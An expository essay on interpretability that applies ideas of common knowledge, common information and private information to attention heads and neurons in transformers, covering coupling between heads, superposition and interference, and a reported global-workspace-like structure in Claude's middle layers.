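A small change in what one reader receives can remove the overlap between two readers. Suppose a stream has four entries (a, b, c, d), reader 1 receives a and b, and reader 2 receives b and c. Their subspaces meet in the direction of b, so b is common knowledge. Now let reader 2 receive b + 0.01d in place of b, where d always lies between 0 and 1. This number is always within 0.01 of b, yet b is no longer common knowledge. If b = 3 and d = 0, reader 2 receives 3, as it would if b were 2.99 and d were 1. In that second state, reader 1 receives 2.99 and cannot rule out that d is 0. If d were 0, reader 2 would receive 2.99, as it would if b were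 2.98 and d were 1. Each such pair of links lowers b by 0.01, so 300 pairs lead from b = 3 to b = 0.

When b is 3, both readers know that b is positive, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for hundreds of levels. But this fails at some higher level, as it did for the two generals, so it is not common knowledge that b is positive.

### Common information

Information theorists met this fragility in 1973. Karakasis and Saad (2026), in *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, explain the definition of common information that Gács and Körner proposed that year. Two observers receive signals X and Y, and each applies a rule to its own signal. The rules f and g must always give the same result, W. The common information is the highest entropy (average information content, in bits) that such a result can have:

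K(X; Y) = the maximum of H(W) such that W = f(X) = g(Y)

A graph can link each value of X to every value of Y that can occur with it. According to *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (2014), the best W is a label for the connected piece of this graph that contains the observed pair. The test for common knowledge follows the same chain of links, so K measures, in bits, how much is common knowledge between someone who has only X and someone who has only Y.

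Karakasis and Saad give an example with three fair coin tosses, A, B and C. If X records A and B, and Y records A and C, both observers know A, and the common information is 1 bit. If X instead records only whether A and B both came up heads, and Y only whether A and C both did, their mutual information is about 0.07 bits, because both still depend on A. But each value of X can occur with each value of Y, so the graph is connected and the common information is zero.

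The gap between mutual information and common information can be much larger. If b and d are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, b and b + 0.01d have a correlation of 0.99995. They have 6.6 bits of mutual information but no common information. Karakasis and Saad report that any two jointly normal variables that are not perfectly correlated have no common information, however much mutual information they have. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) gives the general condition that two signals have common information only if both contain exactly the same varying part. For two linear readers of an unrestricted stream, that part is the shared direction.

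A weaker kind of common information survives small disturbances. Karakasis and Saad describe two microphones that record the same speaker, each with its own background noise. Neither recording determines the voice exactly, but given the voice, the recordings are independent. In 1975 Wyner proposed measuring common information as the least information such an explanatory factor must carry. If the entries of the four-entry stream vary independently, b plays the role of the voice, with or without the 0.01d. Wyner's quantity changes smoothly as the probabilities change, while Gács and Körner's can jump, as *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* points out. Two heads can therefore depend on the same b even when there is no fact about b that both know, know that the other knows, and so on.

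We can roughly estimate how much two generic heads share in this weaker sense from the angles between the subspaces they read. For two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space, the best-matched pair of directions has a cosine of about 0.55. If the stream's entries were independent and normal, the two heads' queries would have roughly 4 bits of mutual information and no common information. In real streams, the variance is less evenly spread. Wang notes that a single dimension accounts for 43% of the stream's variance in GPT-Neo-125M. Any two heads that read a substantial part of that dimension will receive correlated numbers.

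### If the stream can hold only certain values

The results so far assume that the stream can hold any real numbers. But GPT-2 accepts texts of at most 1,024 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,257. The number of possible texts is therefore enormous but finite, and so is the number of vectors that can occur at any position, which reverses the earlier conclusion.

A neuron confuses two different vectors from the finite set only if its read direction is at right angles to the difference between them. Those directions form a slice of the space with zero volume, and the slices for all pairs of vectors together still have zero volume. The same is true for an infinite set whose vectors can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A read direction chosen at random therefore gives a different number for every vector in the set. For example, if the four entries are always 0 or 1, a neuron that reads a + 0.1b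 + 0.01c + 0.001d receives 1.011 for the stream (1, 0, 1, 1), which determines all four entries.

By the injectivity theorem, different texts almost always leave different vectors, so a single weighted sum would generally determine the entire text. Every reader would then know the text, and it would be common knowledge. Changing what reader 2 receives from b to b + 0.01d would have the opposite effect from before. If b and d are each 0 or 1, reader 2 receives 0, 0.01, 1 or 1.01, so b remains common knowledge and reader 2 also learns d.

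Rounding prevents real components from getting that far. A 16-bit number can take at most 65,536 values, but there are about 2.5 billion two-token texts. At this precision, the 64 numbers of a query hold at most 1,024 bits, enough to distinguish all texts of up to about 65 tokens. Even these limits overstate what a component can use, since a head's output may hardly respond to the last few digits of its read-out.

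The exact definition therefore gives opposite answers depending on which streams we assume are possible, and neither assumption has much to do with what a component does. If the stream can take any real values, two heads have no common knowledge, because the definition counts streams that no text produces. If it can take only a finite set of values, everything about the stream is common knowledge between them, because the definition counts differences in decimal places that neither head can use.

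### Common belief instead of common knowledge

Game theorists handle cases that fall just short of common knowledge by replacing certainty with high probability. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) gives the standard version. An event is p-evident if, whenever it occurs, everyone assigns it a probability of at least p. A fact is common p-belief if some p-evident event has occurred, and everyone assigns the fact a probability of at least p whenever that event occurs. With p = 1, this is essentially ordinary common knowledge. In a network, the probability that a component assigns to a fact can be defined as the share of cases with the same read-out in which the fact is true.

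Replacing each "knows" in the endless chain of "everyone knows that everyone knows" with "believes with probability at least p" gives a condition that *Approximate Common Knowledge Revisited* calls iterated p-belief. The paper proves that this condition is much weaker than common p-belief. An event can be iterated p-belief almost all the time, with p as close to 1 as one likes, without ever being common belief even at a level just above one half.

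Whether two readers of the stream can have common p-belief depends on how the signal varies. Suppose first that b is a feature that is equally likely to be off (0) or on (3), and that d is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Reader 1 receives b, and reader 2 receives b + d, with a hundred times more contamination than before. When b is 3 and reader 2's number is above 2, reader 1's input implies an 84% probability that reader 2's number is above 2, and reader 2's input implies a probability of at least about 82% that b is 3. So "b is 3" is then common 0.8-belief, though it can never be common knowledge, because d can take any value. With b + 0.01d, the same calculation gives a p of practically 1.

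Suppose instead that b is spread evenly between 0 and 10, that d is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that reader 2 receives b + 0.01d. The contamination is tiny, yet "b is above 1" is never common p-belief for any p above one half. A p-evident event that could support it would have a lowest value t of b and a lowest value s of reader 2's number. At b = t, reader 1 must assign probability at least p to reader 2's number being at least s. At s, reader 2 must assign probability at least p to b being at least t. If s = t + 0.01g, with g between 0 and 1, those probabilities are 1 − g and g, which can't both be above one half. Any p-evident event must therefore extend down to b = 0, where "b is above 1" is false.

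So two heads can come close to common knowledge of whether a feature is on or off, even with substantial interference. But if the feature varies by degrees, slight differences between their read-outs prevent them from coming close to common knowledge of whether it is above a threshold, wherever the threshold is set.

### Which connections the weights permit

So far the comparison has been between two readers. What one component can learn about another also depends on how well the directions that the other writes match the directions it reads. Wang measures this match with a coupling coefficient:

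C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the matrix the writer uses to add to the stream, R is the matrix the reader uses to read from it, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C² is an average of the squared cosines between the writer's output directions and the reader's input directions, weighted by how strongly each component uses them. C is 0 if the reader can read nothing the writer adds, and 1 if both use the same single direction. If the two sets of directions are randomly oriented, C² averages exactly 1 divided by the width of the stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

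Wang computed the coefficient for seven models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and Pythia families, with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Each pair of heads has separate scores for the later head's query, key and value. Wang calls a pair super-coupled if it scores at least two standard deviations above chance and avoidant if it scores at least two below.

| Later head reads through its | GPT-2 small: super-coupled / avoidant | Pythia-6.9B: super-coupled / avoidant |
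|---|---|---|
| Key | 55% / 34% | 84% / 4% |
| Query | 61% / 27% | 50% / 10% |
| Value | 25% / 65% | 31% / 50% |

In a randomly initialised model, only 2–3% of pairs fall on either side, so training produces both patterns, but at different times. In Pythia-160m, most key and query pairs were already super-coupled after 1,000 training steps, and none were avoidant. Avoidance spread between steps 1,000 and 4,000 and kept growing until the end of training.

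An avoidant reader gets less of a writer's output than a randomly oriented one would, so avoidance is the closest these weights come to blocking one component from reading another. The blocking is usually only partial. For one pair of heads in GPT-2 small, Wang calculated that perfectly perpendicular subspaces would score 36 standard deviations below chance, while the median avoidant pair in that model scores between 7 and 10 below. The scales of different pairs are only roughly comparable, but the difference is large.

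Wang compared each pair of heads in GPT-2 small with other pairs of the same type and the same distance in layers, and kept 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates as strong connections. Most heads in layers 0 and 1 are broadcasters, meaning that many later heads read what they write. Heads in the middle and later layers are mostly receivers. Strong connections are more common between distant layers. About 11–14% of pairs at least eight layers apart have one, compared with 6.4% of pairs in adjacent layers. Heads in layer 0, for example, connect weakly with heads in layers 1 to 7 but strongly with those in layers 10 and 11.

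Some pairs of neurons have their own connections. For two neurons, C is the cosine between the direction one writes and the direction the other reads. Of the 623 million candidate pairs in GPT-2 small, 140,927 have a cosine of 0.2 or more, compared with about 14 expected by chance. Wang calls the 2,066 pairs with a cosine of at least 0.5 wires. On ordinary text, the activity of wired neurons has a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs, so the model appears to use at least some of these connections. But the connections are not exclusive, because the reading neuron also receives whatever other components add along its read direction.

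Ablation results give some evidence of how much information one head has that its neighbours lack. Wang disabled heads by fixing their output at its average value. In GPT-2 small, the induction community has 30 heads and accounted for nearly all of the model's copying from context. Disabling only its five induction heads removed 60.8% of the copying, and disabling only the other 25 removed 72.9%. These shares total well over 100%, so the two groups' contributions overlap heavily. In GPT-2 medium, disabling the five heads that attend most like induction heads removed only 4.7% of the copying, while disabling the whole community of 47 removed 93.4%. If other heads can make up for the loss of one, they probably have access to much of the same information.

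The comparison with random sets of heads is strong in GPT-2 small, where disabling a random set with the same number of heads in each layer as the community typically removed only 1.9%. It is much weaker elsewhere. In GPT-Neo-125M, such random sets removed 97.1%, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the layer-matched sets removed 90.5%, but the community is so large that half of each set came from the community itself. Random sets drawn only from outside it removed 2.9%.

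Wang states that the map shows which connections the weights allow, whether or not the model uses them on any text. All seven models are small by 2026 standards, and the ablations test only one ability.

### Channels one or two dimensions wide

*Talking Heads* took connections that earlier research had traced, mainly in GPT-2 small, and examined how many dimensions each one uses. Its main example is the sentence "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". A mover head copies a name from the context to the output. Four inhibition heads in earlier layers steer it away from the name that has occurred twice. A duplicate-token head in a still earlier layer detects the repetition and passes that information to the inhibition heads.

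*Talking Heads* split each head's weight matrix into 64 parts, each of which reads one direction and writes one direction, and scored each part against the later head. In the inhibition heads, a single part dominated, and in one of these heads it scored five standard deviations above the average of the head's parts. The duplicate-token head reached the inhibition heads through two parts. Removing the dominant part from one inhibition head usually weakened the mover head's preference for the right name by 7–14%, but the effect was slight for one of the four heads.

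The same method found no dominant part in the connection from an earlier head to the keys of an induction head. Wang ranks this earlier head, which attends to the previous token, as the top writer into the keys of every induction head in GPT-2 small. Together, these results suggest that the connection is strong but spread over many dimensions. Some channels in the stream are very narrow, but this is not a general rule.

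The inhibition signal carries information about position. The experimenters replaced an inhibition head's output with a point on its line. Moving that point along the line shifted the mover head's attention from the first name to the second, whichever names they were. The experimenters also swapped the signals on these lines between nearly identical sentences, which reduced the model's preference for the right name by 97.5% but flipped its answer in only 35% of cases.

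In these two-name sentences, the signal is either positive or negative, much like the on-or-off feature. Two heads that both read it could therefore have common p-belief, with a high p, about which name to avoid. This is harder with longer lists. When the task was to name the one item missing from a second list, the experimenters needed three inhibition directions to steer the mover head, and each list position had its own region of that three-dimensional space. Once a list had nine or ten items, the regions became small and began to fragment, so slight differences between two readings would more often put them in different regions.

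This evidence comes mainly from weights, interventions, or sentences built for the purpose, but some comes from ordinary text. *Talking Heads* found that the inhibition heads are most active in lists and other passages where a writer would avoid repetition, such as after the commas in a series. Wang describes further work on real inputs. In Llama-3-8B, Tang and colleagues (2026) exchanged parts of the stream and found that a subspace of about 70 dimensions carries most of the effect of information about the task given in the prompt. Each head can read up to 128 dimensions through each of its matrices, so a single head could read the whole subspace. Yongzhong Xu (2026) grouped heads by which ones are active together and tested the groups by disabling them. Attribution graphs, another recent method, trace which learned features feed into which others on a particular prompt. Wang considers this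 method complementary to the map, since an attribution graph covers the channels one prompt uses and the map covers all the channels the weights permit.

### Private or only addressed?

When two heads communicate through a one-dimensional channel, the vector that carries the signal still goes to every later component at that position. Wang compares channels to radio frequencies, and anyone with a receiver tuned to a frequency can pick up what is sent on it. The mover head receives the inhibition signal because its query matrix picks up the signal's direction, and nothing in the stream prevents another head from doing the same.

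The inhibition channel does not seem exclusive in practice either. Four heads write to the mover head in this way, and *Talking Heads* reports that choosing a different mover head made little difference, which suggests that several heads read the signal. If so, whatever they all read exactly is common knowledge among them and may be unknown to other components.

Even heads outside the group will usually receive some of the signal. A head that reads 64 dimensions of a 768-dimensional stream at random picks up on average 64/768, or about 8%, of the squared length of any given direction, which corresponds to 29% of the signal's strength. A neuron with a random read direction typically picks up around 4% of the strength. A reader receives none of the signal only if its subspace is exactly perpendicular to it, and training would have to bring that about. Avoidant pairs come closer to this, but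 avoidance need not serve secrecy, since ignoring irrelevant signals also reduces interference. Wang leaves open why value connections have more avoidant pairs than super-coupled ones.

Whether the channel counts as private also depends on the time scale. The weights are fixed during a forward pass, so a component whose read-out excludes a direction has no access to what is there. The readers therefore have different partitions, which is enough for private information in the thin sense. During training, if reading that direction would reduce the model's error, gradient descent can turn another head's weights towards it, and the head already using the direction cannot prevent this. A bidder in an auction, by contrast, can keep her valuation to herself even if others would gain by learning it.

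For a fixed network, "addressed" is therefore usually the more accurate word. The weights determine which readers receive a signal strongly, and most others still receive it faintly. Whether they can use the faint signal depends on how many other signals lie along the same directions.

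## Does packing many features into few dimensions hide information from some readers?

The stream probably doesn't have a separate dimension for everything it carries, so the faint signals that most components receive from one another may cause confusion. Interpretability researchers describe what a network represents in terms of features, which are properties of the input such as "is written in French" or "mentions a dog". According to *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024), earlier researchers found about twelve million interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet and thought the full number was probably orders of magnitude larger. A stream has only thousands of dimensions, so it could hold that many features only in superposition, meaning that their directions are not all at right angles. A component that reads along one feature's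 direction then also picks up part of any feature whose direction is not at right angles to it.

Such counts are uncertain because nobody has an independent list of a trained network's features. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a common method of finding features scores almost as well on several tests when its directions barely move from their random starting points. The clearest results therefore come from small models whose features the experimenters choose.

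### Why rare features can share dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compress a list of feature values into a shorter vector and then rebuild it. Each feature was either absent (zero) or a random value between 0 and 1. The rebuilding step ended with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became rarer. When the features were always present, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

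Storing two features in opposite directions along one dimension shows why rarity helps. Suppose the dimension holds x₁ − x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the features' values. If only feature 1 is present, a ReLU of this number returns x₁. If only feature 2 is present, a ReLU of its negative returns x₂. Mistakes occur only when both are present, which happens 1% of the time if each is present 10% of the time and they are independent. Without a ReLU, the best weighted read-out explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, as Shi and colleagues note, the unexplained share shrinks towards zero as the features become rarer.

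The pentagon also relies on a bias, a constant that the network adds before the ReLU. A negative bias removes small positive readings caused by other features. When each of the five features is absent 90% of the time, none is present in 59% of cases, exactly one in 33%, and two or more in 8%.

### Five features in two dimensions

In this example, the five features have directions of length 1 at angles of 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees. Reader 1 is a component that reads only along feature 1's direction, reader 2 only along feature 2's, and so on. Each reader's number is the sum, over the active features, of the feature's strength times the cosine of the angle between its direction and the reader's.

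| Active features | Stream | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 | Reader 4 | Reader 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 at strength 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 1 and 3 at strength 1 | (0.191, 0.588) | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 at strength 0.618 | (0.191, 0.588) | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 4 at strength 1 | (0.191, −0.588) | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.191 | 0.618 |

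When feature 1 is alone, a bias of −0.309 followed by a ReLU correctly leaves a positive number only for reader 1. The same rule fails when features 1 and 3 are both present. These features point 144 degrees apart, so they mostly cancel, and their sum points in the direction of feature 2, which lies between them. Readers 1 and 3 each receive 0.191, which the bias and ReLU reduce to zero, so both miss a feature that is present. Reader 2 receives 0.618 and still has 0.309 after the bias, although feature 2 is absent.

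### Collisions and interference

The second and third rows contain the same vector, so no component that receives only this vector can tell the two cases apart, whatever its computing power. This collision puts the two states in the same group of every such reader's information partition, so it removes information but creates no asymmetry among them. A reader could still guess. Basis pursuit, a standard method, picks the explanation with the smallest total strength, which is feature 2 at 0.618 rather than features 1 and 3 with a total of 2. That is a reasonable guess when features are rare, but it is wrong in this case.

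This collision exists because a feature's strength can take any value between 0 and 1. If each feature is either off (0) or on (1), feature 2 cannot have strength 0.618, and the 32 possible combinations give 31 different vectors, with only "all on" and "all off" coinciding. A component that reads both dimensions can then detect that features 1 and 3 are on, but one that reads a single direction may not. Reader 1 receives 0.191 whether feature 1 is on with feature 3 or with feature 4. Reader 2 receives 0.618 in the first case and −0.5 in the second, so it can distinguish them. This is interference, in which the vector distinguishes the cases but some read-outs do not. Unlike a collision, interference creates an informational asymmetry.

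Extra computation can also help. In the on/off version, reader 1's 0.191 determines that feature 1 is on, because no combination without feature 1 gives that number. But feature 2 alone gives reader 1 a higher number, 0.309, so no single cutoff can separate "on" from "off". One neuron with a bias and a ReLU therefore cannot use the information in the read-out, but a few neurons working together could apply a rule that treats 0.191 as on and 0.309 as off.

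Exact collisions should be extremely rare in a trained transformer, because different texts almost always produce different vectors. Near-collisions, in which two vectors differ by too little for any later component to respond, are more plausible. But a collision affects the vector at only one position, so a head that also reads an earlier position, where feature 3 may appear without feature 1, could still detect feature 3. The resulting asymmetry would come from the head's access to another position.

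### How much a stronger reader gains

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, measure the gap between weak and strong readers. Suppose a layer with d dimensions stores m features, at most k of them active at once. Feature j has strength z(j) and adds z(j) times a direction a(j) to the vector. A linear reader for feature i multiplies the vector by its own direction b(i) and receives

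the sum over all features j of z(j) × ⟨b(i), a(j)⟩

where ⟨b, a⟩ is the product that measures how far two directions align. The terms with j different from i are the interference. For every combination of up to k active features to be readable within a fixed error, linear readers need a width of order at least (k² / log k) × log(m/k), and order k² × log m is enough. A nonlinear method such as basis pursuit can manage with order k × log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the width that a strong reader needs, but roughly quadruples the width that linear readers need. In both cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the width.

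A neuron also has a bias and a nonlinear function, but Garg and colleagues find that these do not significantly raise the number of features that can be stored. This is compatible with the ReLU's success with the opposite pair, because the ReLU does well on average when features are rare, while Garg and colleagues require small errors for every permitted combination. Basis pursuit solves an optimisation problem over all m features at once, which no single head or neuron does. The largest gap is therefore probably between a network's components and an outside analyst with a computer, rather than between two components.

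Interference depends on b(i) as well as a(j), so it is a property of a writer and a reader together. Two features that are not at right angles can still be read without interference if each reader's direction is at right angles to the other feature. The pentagon has too many features for this to work. Rotating reader 1's direction 18 degrees away from feature 1 can remove the interference from feature 2, but the reader then receives 0.951 from feature 1 and −0.951 from feature 3, which cancel when both are on.

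### Is interference noise?

In games with private monitoring, chance can make a player's signal go wrong. Interference involves no chance. In the pentagon, reader 1 receives

x₁ + 0.309 × (x₂ + x₅) − 0.809 × (x₃ + x₄)

The same text gives the same error every time, so running the model again does not average it out. But reader 1 receives only a single number, so it can't subtract the contributions of x₂ to x₅. Relative to that number, the error behaves like random noise.

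In game theory, a state includes the outcome of any chance event, so a player's signal is always a function of the state. Interference can therefore take the place of noise in a game-theoretic model, if the model uses the right probabilities. But the model should not treat the errors as independent across readers. If the five features vary independently and by equal amounts, the errors of readers 1 and 2 have a correlation of about 0.10, and those of readers 1 and 3 about −0.27. Such correlations can matter a great deal, as they did in Wolitzky's two-round game.

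Another difference is that a component with the right inputs can remove interference. The noise for reader 1 comes from x₃, which is a signal for another reader. A component that receives x₃ separately can add back the 0.809 × x₃ that feature 3 subtracted. No player in Wolitzky's game can remove a chance error this way.

### Computing with overlapping features

Later layers must also compute new features from the stored ones, which is much more demanding than storage. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) considers a layer that must compute, for every pair of m on/off features, whether both are on. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons. In the paper's alternative, each neuron adds up a small random set of features, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if at least two features in its set are on.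 To check whether features a and b are both on, a later read-out averages the neurons whose sets contain both. Suppose there are 20 such neurons, and one of their sets also contains c. If a and c are on but b is off, that neuron gives 1 and the others give 0, so the average is 0.05, close to the correct answer of 0.

Even when the inputs are in superposition, one such layer needs only about √m neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors. (The paper's abstract gives a weaker bound of m^(2/3).) Over many layers, small errors could grow exponentially, so Hänni and colleagues insert extra layers that shrink them. A network of width d can then emulate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5.

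Adler and Shavit prove a limit in the other direction by counting. A layer that can rearrange 1,000 on/off features into any order needs a different setting of its weights for each of the 1,000! orders, so the weights must hold about 8,530 bits. In general, m′ outputs need on the order of m′ log m′ bits. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n features. They also construct a network that computes ANDs of features without errors and comes close to this limit. It routes the inputs of each AND to a small set of neurons that overlaps little with the sets for other outputs. In later work, Adler and others found the same technique in small networks trained by gradient descent.

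In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel extend the idea from logical operations to entire small networks. They argue that one large network can contain T small ones, each with n parameters, if only k are in use at a time. The large network needs about kTn parameters. The original calculation let errors grow too much from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* corrects this with a different construction.

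| Work | What it bounds | Result, without constants and logarithms | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hänni and colleagues | Neurons that suffice to compute logical functions of m features | √m for a single layer, m^(2/3) per layer for deep circuits | On/off features, few on at once, very large m |
| Adler and Shavit | Neurons needed, and neurons that suffice, for m′ logical outputs | √m′ in both cases | On/off features, a small fixed number on at once, outputs in a set order, fixed bits per weight |
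| *Circuits in Superposition* | Parameters that suffice for T small networks | kTn | Few networks in use, each able to withstand some noise |
| *Circuits in Superposition 2* | Circuits that fit into a network of width D | D²/(zd²) for small average errors, D²/(z²d²) for small errors on every input | Few active circuits, inactive ones unaffected by small disturbances, unrelated weights |

If D is 1,000, d is 10 and z is 5, the last formulas give 2,000 and 400 circuits, compared with 100 if each circuit had its own neurons. In small networks, constant factors may cancel this gain. A comment on *Rotations in Superposition*, an experiment with hand-set weights, reports that the updated construction works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. For the same D and d, that allows only 40 circuits. At that threshold, superposition would allow more circuits than separate neurons only if D were more than 250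 times d.

*The Ball and the Box* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion about a different quantity, the number of features that a layer with a fixed width and a fixed number of active features can store while readers still get the right answer. If the width is large enough relative to the number of active features, computing a conjunction (whether several features are all on) doesn't reduce this capacity below what it is for reading the features themselves. Adler and Shavit's limit on how many outputs a given number of weights can specify still applies. The paper also finds that capacity depends heavily on the reader's bias. For conjunctions, setting the bias at the midpoint instead of its best value reduces the capacity from m features to m^(1/4), for example from 100 million to 100.

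These results add a limit on the information a component can use, beyond the limit set by the directions it reads. An MLP layer may read all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream and still be able to act on only a fraction of the features stored there.

They also suggest that a network works better if its components discard information about one another. In *Circuits in Superposition 2*, the main source of error is active circuits leaking into inactive ones, which then pass the disturbance back to the active circuits in the next layer. An inactive circuit's input varies slightly with what the active circuits are doing, so under the exact definition of knowledge it knows something about them. The construction limits the error by using the flat part of the ReLU, which maps these small variations to zero and so removes that knowledge.

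Real models may also correct errors. As weak evidence, Hänni and colleagues cite a follow-up study of GPT-2 small that found plateaus, regions in which small changes to a vector hardly affect the output. The constructions use only layers of neurons, so they do not show how attention heads handle interference.

### What a network can afford not to know

Training can reduce interference wherever it raises the loss, so perhaps what remains is only what the network can afford not to know. The toy models give this idea a precise form. For a version without a ReLU, Elhage and colleagues write the loss as roughly

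the sum over i of I(i) × (1 − ‖W(i)‖²)² + the sum over i ≠ j of I(j) × (W(j) · W(i))²

where I(i) is the importance of feature i and W(i) is its direction. The first sum is the cost of failing to represent features. The second is the cost of interference, weighted by the importance of the feature it disturbs. Training therefore has most reason to protect important features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) draws the same conclusion, that frequent or important features, and those that need small errors, tend to get cleaner directions, while rare or unimportant ones are cheaper to pack together. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), the best allocation gives each feature capacity in proportion to how much it improves the reconstruction. A network with 1,000 interpretable features might then need only 50 neurons to avoid interference if most of the features are rarely active.

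There is some evidence that training responds to interference in this way. An author of *Circuits in Superposition 2* trained small one-layer networks and found that their circuits were not confined to a few neurons each. When she added noise to the inputs, to mimic the interference that later layers receive, each circuit was confined to a few neurons. She describes these experiments as unfinished.

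However, an acceptable average loss can hide serious failures on particular inputs. The pentagon works when one feature is present, so training can produce it despite its failures on the 8% of inputs where two or more are. Someone looking for harmful combinations can choose those inputs however rare they are. Elhage and colleagues found preliminary signs that superposition is linked to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. Shi and colleagues list this vulnerability among the phenomena that researchers have tried to explain by superposition.

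Ordinary training can leave interference between features that hurts performance. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Kong and colleagues showed in 2025 that reducing this interference improves performance even when the number of parameters stays the same. Even ideal training would have to divide a limited width and a limited number of weights among many uses, so making one feature easier to read could make others harder to read.

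The whole network also shares the budget, so training puts no separate pressure on reader 1 to correct its error if another component makes up for it before the final output. Reader 1 may therefore lack information that would improve its own read-out, even when this does not make the network as a whole perform worse. This supports the thin claim that components have different information. But whereas the car seller keeps quiet because disclosure would cost her money, reader 1's error persists because the capacity needed to remove it reduces the shared loss more elsewhere, or because training has not found a better arrangement.

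## Do language models have an internal broadcast that many components read?

A network of limited width cannot make every feature easy for every component to read, but it could make a few features easy for most components to read and leave the rest to the circuits that use them. Global workspace theory proposes this kind of arrangement for the brain. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported evidence of something similar in language models.

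### A theory about who can read what

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, starts from the idea that the brain contains many specialised processors, for example for vision, language and movement (*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, 2026). These run in parallel and largely in isolation, so one processor's results are not normally available to the others. The theory adds a shared store, the global workspace, which admits a few of these results and broadcasts them to all the processors. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache developed a neural version of the theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux. In that version, neurons with long fibres connect distant parts of the cortex and carry the broadcast.

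According to the theory, a person is conscious of something, in the sense that they can report it and reason with it, when it has entered the workspace. Philosophers dispute whether this also explains what experience feels like, but that dispute doesn't affect which components can read which information.

The theory is easy to state in terms of information partitions. Until a result enters the workspace, only the processor that computed it can distinguish the states that the result separates, and afterward every processor can. If every processor always reads the whole workspace, the workspace's contents are also common knowledge, because there is no possible state in which a processor missed the broadcast.

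Researchers had connected global workspace theory to AI before 2026. In 2023, Butlin and colleagues derived a list of "indicator properties" from the theory and its rivals, for assessing AI systems by how they work. In 2021, Goyal and colleagues built a workspace into a network as a narrow module that its parts share. An ordinary transformer has no such module, so it can have a workspace only if training produces one.

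### The Jacobian lens

In a transformer, every layer receives the residual stream, a shared store of everything that earlier layers have written. But a workspace holds only a small selection that many components can use. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for such a selection, starting from the fact that people can usually put conscious thoughts into words. They searched for directions in the stream that make a model more likely to produce a particular word, either immediately or later in the text.

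Their method, the Jacobian lens, considers a tiny change to the stream h(l, t) at layer l and position t. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final vector at that position and at later ones. For a small enough change, the effect is proportional to the change, and a matrix of derivatives called the Jacobian gives the proportions. Gurnee and colleagues averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

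J(l) = the average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t) over prompts, positions t, and positions t′ at or after t

The lens then uses J(l) as a stand-in for all the layers after l:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J(l) × h))

Here W is the matrix that turns the model's final vector into a score for every token, norm is the normalisation applied before W, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of tokens.

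Because of the averaging, the lens gives more weight to directions that tend to lead to a word wherever they occur than to directions that do so in only one text. For example, a direction that raises the score of "spider" by 1 in all 1,000 prompts has an average effect of 1, while one that does so in only one prompt has an average effect of 0.001.

At each layer, every token in the vocabulary has a direction called its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors overlap, and together they normally span the whole stream. Any vector in the stream is then a combination of them, but only some are close to a combination of just a few. Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of vectors that are sums of nonnegative multiples of a small number of J-lens vectors, typically up to 25. The J-space is therefore a set of patterns in the same dimensions that carry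 everything else, rather than a separate channel. A component can't avoid it by reading only directions at right angles to all the J-lens vectors, because there are normally none.

Experimenters can also use the lens to change what the stream contains. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the spider, which the text never names. The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured how much of the "spider" vector and of the "ant" vector the stream contained, then exchanged the two amounts, leaving everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. The model's top answer then changed from 8 to 6.

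### A small selection in the middle layers

Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5, with layers numbered by depth from 0 to 100. In roughly the first third of the model, the lens returns mostly noise. Between about layer 38 and layer 92, the top tokens often name concepts that appear in neither the text nor the output, and a concept tends to stay near the top over several positions. In the last few layers, the top tokens become predictions of the next token. Gurnee and colleagues call the middle band the workspace. They do not know whether the early layers lack such content or the lens fails to detect it.

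They rebuilt the stream from J-lens vectors to measure how much this band holds, adding vectors until another one helped no more than a random direction would. This took about 25 vectors at a typical position. The vectors explained at most 10% of the stream's variance beyond what the same number of random directions explained. Most of what the stream carries is therefore outside the J-space.

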